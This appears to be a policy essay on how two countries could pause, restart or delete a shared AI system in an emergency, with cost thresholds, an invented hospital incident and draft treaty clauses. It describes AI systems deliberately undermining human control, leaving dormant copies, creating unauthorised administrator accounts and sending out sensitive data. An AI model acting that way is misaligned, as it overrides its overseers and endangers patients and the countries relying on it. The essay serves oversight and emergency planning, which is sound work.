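Relying on one intermediary is quick when that person answers, but when they don't, nobody can halt the system, not even the president. If the contact answers nine times out of ten, one attempt in ten fails. A second contact on each shift would cut that to one in a hundred, if the two contacts' absences are independent.

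Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling the alarm on CRITIC, the channel that US agencies have used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In CRITIC's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, the system delivered each message to every recipient at once and overrode less urgent traffic. An alarm about a shared AI system should also reach both countries at the same time, so that neither has to wonder what the other is withholding.

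Someone still has to decide whether an alarm is serious. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practice them regularly.

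*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, automatic circuit breakers cut the connection and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. In an adversarial incident, where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, officials authorize increasingly drastic steps, up to switching off critical infrastructure, and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

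An officer on night duty will rarely know which kind of incident she is facing, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification. The officer can order a pause in either case and let investigators find the cause afterwards. The kind of incident matters more when restarting the system. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original danger, and that a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices.

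Perez wants it to be possible to stop an agent at several independent points. The law would require whoever controls each point to keep its stop working, and would let the authorities order a stop at the infrastructure level, such as on a cloud host's servers. Because any stop can fail, Perez also calls for fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

Chatham House advises governments to draft agreements before a crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases called HFCs and was fully drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it. An unsigned draft could help diplomats in a crisis that lasts for weeks, but it would give an engineer on the night shift no authority to shut the system down. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions, subject to judicial limits.

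### The US-China channel and the Abu Dhabi data centers

On September 25, 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's State Council announced the channel in almost the same words, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

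A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as cyber and biological threats from groups outside government. Bessent said a recent incident, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, had helped persuade China that the technology was powerful.

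On November 10 he still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

The announced channel is for warnings, and neither government has said that it would let the other order a pause. Even a warning could go unanswered. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test AI models often lack authority and the officials who have it often cannot evaluate the models. Each end of the channel would need someone on duty who can read a technical log and someone who can act on it.

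The United States and the United Arab Emirates are sharing computing hardware. In May 2025 they announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate its first large cluster. The announcements did not identify anyone who could order the servers shut down.

Under that division of work, the American operators could stop the software, and the Emirati authorities could enter the buildings or cut the power. The US government could refuse licenses for more chips or give orders to the American companies. If an Emirati minister and an American official gave opposite orders, the staff would have no published rule for choosing between them.

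### When a pause is worth its cost

An officer who cannot reach her superiors needs a test that she can apply herself. Acting has a cost, C, whether or not the danger is real. Waiting risks a harm, H, with probability p, so its average cost is p × H. She should act when p × H is greater than C, or:

p > C ÷ H

If a pause costs $5 million and would avert $2 billion of harm, it is justified when the probability of that harm is above 0.25 percent. Deletion costing $1 billion would need a probability above 50 percent. Even that threshold is too low when a pause is available, because the officer should then count in favor of deletion only the harm that a pause would not prevent.

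| Action | Cost | Harm averted | Justified above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with a tested fallback | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.25% |
| Pause, without a fallback | $300 million | $2 billion | 15% |
| Deletion, if a pause is impossible | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| Deletion, after a pause that works | $1 billion | $100 million | Never |

The figures are invented. The $100 million in the last row represents the remaining risk that thieves steal the stored weights. Deletion would cost ten times as much as the harm it averts, so it would not be justified even if that harm were certain.

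The same arithmetic gives the cost of waiting for permission. Suppose the danger is 10 percent likely and the $2 billion of harm would build up evenly over ten hours. Each minute of delay would then cost about $333,000 on average, so spending fifteen minutes trying to reach a minister would cost $5 million, as much as the pause.

No officer can tell a probability of 0.2 percent from one of 0.3 percent. She usually doesn't need to, because two separate records of a model doing something forbidden put the probability far above both.

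False alarms are a harder problem. If one severe alarm in 200 is real, the rule favors pausing every time, because 200 pauses cost $1 billion and prevent $2 billion of harm. But after 199 needless interruptions, a ministry may ignore the next one or leave the system. The two countries would have to improve the monitors or start with a cheaper step, such as cutting off one tool.

A pause may also harm one country and benefit the other. For example, it could disrupt hospitals in one to prevent a loss in the other, and each officer will be tempted to count only her own country's losses. The agreement should require officers to count both countries' losses, and require the country that benefits to compensate the other. It should also specify how to weigh deaths against money, so that an officer on duty at night doesn't have to decide.

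### An invented case, minute by minute

In this invented case, an American company has trained a model, and a second firm hosts it in another country. The US health department and the host country's health ministry both use the model to assign hospital beds and order medicines. Each country has a duty officer at work around the clock and three keyholders, any two of whom can speak for that country. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in the host country, the developer's chief executive is on a flight with no internet connection and the health minister is in surgery.

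| Time after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | A monitor detects the model creating administrator accounts on a hospital network. The alarm reaches both duty officers, the developer's safety desk and the host's engineer |
| 2 minutes | The host country's duty officer finds the same accounts in the hospital's own log |
| 4 minutes | She has the engineer cut the model's access to that network. A colleague starts calling the chief executive and the minister |
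| 7 minutes | New accounts appear on a second network, and she orders a full pause |
| 10 minutes | The engineer finishes authenticating the order and warns the hospitals |
| 12 minutes | He pauses the model, checks that its output and outgoing connections have stopped, and tells the officer |
| 15 minutes | The American duty officer receives formal notice and confirms it |
| 1 hour | All six keyholders receive a written report |
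| 6 hours | The deputy minister takes over from the minister, and the day shift relieves the night shift |
| 9 hours | The chief executive lands and reads the report |
| 3 days | Two keyholders in each country approve a limited restart |

The officer already has the authority to pause the model, so she does not wait for an answer to the colleague's calls, which are a courtesy. The two absences do not change what happens in the first fifteen minutes.

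The engineer must confirm that the order is genuine before he stops anything. The order lists the copies to stop and carries a serial number, an expiry time and a digital signature from a device the officer keeps with her. His computer verifies the signature, and the serial number and expiry time prevent anyone from reusing an old order. He then calls her back on a number printed in the agreement. He does not rely on recognizing her voice, because software can imitate a voice from a short recording.

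If the signature system is down, the callback alone is enough to authorize a pause. Based on the figures above, another fifteen minutes of checks would do as much harm as obeying a forged order. A restart can wait, so it always requires both checks.

The engineer warns the hospitals through a separate messaging service, since the model might read a warning on its own network. The hospitals switch to an older model that runs on different servers with different passwords. Each hospital has tested this model on the same work. If investigators suspect that the older model has the same fault, staff use printed bed lists and order medicines by phone. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. In the table of costs, a working fallback lowers the threshold for a pause from 15 percent to 0.25 percent.

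The notice to the American duty officer covers what has stopped, the evidence, who gave the order, which leaders cannot be reached and when the next call will be. She can examine the logs herself and warn American hospitals. If she disagrees, she can take her objection to the keyholders, but she cannot tell the engineer to restart the model.

At the six-hour handover, the deputy minister learns that the minister is in surgery and will be out of reach all day, so he plans to make the coming decisions himself. The chief executive can add evidence when she lands, but she has no power to lift the pause, so there is no risk that she will reverse it after reading only part of a report.

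Investigators find that a software update accidentally exposed an administrator's password to the model. They replace the password, delete the new accounts, look for other copies of the model, and read every earlier alert about it. The model restarts at one hospital in each country, where it may suggest bed assignments but cannot change records. Its other functions return over the following week.

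### Either country to stop, both to restart

In the invented case, the duty officer ordered the pause alone. The keyholders would have been needed if she had wrongly decided that the alarm was harmless, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27. The keyholders need the power to order a pause over her objection, and the two countries have to decide whether one country's keyholders can do so without the other's.

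If each keyholder independently answers nine times out of ten, a country can reach at least two of its three keyholders with probability 0.972. Both countries can do so with probability 0.972², or about 0.945, and at least one can with probability 1 − 0.028², or about 0.999. A rule that requires both countries therefore fails about once in 18 emergencies, and a rule that accepts either fails about once in 1,300.

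Letting either country act alone also makes a wrongful pause more likely. If each keyholder has a 1 percent chance of acting wrongly, the risk that two in the same country do so is about one in 1,700, compared with about one in 11 million for two in each country. The first risk is tolerable for a pause that costs $5 million but far too high for deletion. Deletion can wait until the next day, so being unable to assemble everyone on one night in 18 hardly matters.

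A broken connection between the countries widens the difference between the two rules. Suppose the connection has a 5 percent chance of being down, and that only the host country's keyholders can contact the host when it is. The rule that requires both countries now works with probability 0.898, while the rule that accepts either still works with probability 0.998.

### Four clauses and how they could fail

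Both governments, the developer and the host would sign the same text, so the engineer would not have to work out whether a foreign official may give him orders.

> **Pausing.** Either country's duty officer, or any two of its keyholders, may order the host to pause the system. If no duty officer answers the host within ten minutes of a severe alarm, the host shall pause the system without an order. Nobody who obeys an authenticated order in good faith is liable for the losses it causes.

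An attacker who steals an officer's device and diverts her telephone could forge a shutdown order. The direct loss would be small, but a criminal might want the hospitals on their fallback just before attacking them. The formal notice offers some protection, because the officer in the other country would call her counterpart and learn that she had ordered nothing. An attacker could also exploit the ten-minute rule by setting off an alarm and jamming the phones, without forging an order. Removing that rule would be worse, because the model would keep running whenever nobody answered.

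This clause could also kill patients if a hospital has come to rely on the model and let its fallback lapse. Staff forget how to use printed bed lists, and an administrator under pressure may record a test that never took place. The agreement should require each hospital to work for a full day without the model, with inspectors from the other country present, before it connects and every three months afterward. A hospital that fails should lose its connection at a planned time, when doctors are ready, so that it does not first discover the problem in an emergency.

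> **Succession.** If the holder of a post misses two calls on different networks within five minutes, the next person on that post's list takes over the holder's powers under this agreement. The holder may take them back after reading the written record. Each list shall include at least three people in at least two cities.

The most likely failure is an out-of-date list of keyholders. A keyholder changes jobs, nobody updates the phone number, and calls go unanswered. A monthly test call would catch most of these errors. A change of government could cause a more serious failure if two people claim to be the minister. The host should then follow the last list that both governments signed until both sign another, so that neither claimant can quickly replace the keyholders.

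> **Deletion.** Nobody may delete the last copy of the model weights until at least 30 days after a pause begins. Two keyholders in each country must approve the deletion in writing, and silence does not count as approval.

One country could refuse indefinitely, leaving the weights of a dangerous model in storage, where someone might steal them. Encrypting the weights and dividing the key between the two countries reduces that risk without destroying them. The clause could also give false comfort, because the American developer probably has its own copy. Deleting the host's copy would then end the host country's access to the model without removing the danger. The agreement needs a register of every copy, and the developer has to keep it current, since in July OpenAI needed ten days to find all of its own copies.

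> **Restart.** The system stays paused until two keyholders in each country approve a restart, after reading every earlier alert about the system. If one country refuses for seven days, three experts whom both countries chose in advance must decide whether the fault is repaired. Until then, neither country may run any copy.

After two days of working from printed bed lists, the host country's ministry could order the host to restart the model anyway. The divided key would prevent this if the engineer had encrypted the weights during the pause, but it would not stop the American developer from running its own copy at home. The host country would therefore be more restricted than the United States. To correct this, the developer would have to encrypt its working copies under the same divided key. It would probably resist, because a foreign government could then keep it from using its own product.

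Inspectors could detect a secret restart at some sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates monitoring inside data centers as ready to use, but places chips that enforce limits by themselves in its lowest readiness category. Inspectors could watch the buildings both countries have declared, but would probably miss a copy running somewhere else.

A country that discovers a restart can disconnect its own hospitals and block traffic from the model. If those steps protect it, necessity would not excuse a break-in. It could also demand an immediate inspection and suspend its payments to the developer, if the agreement allows. Its strongest protection is probably the fallback, because a ministry whose hospitals can manage for a week without the model has much less reason to restart it early.
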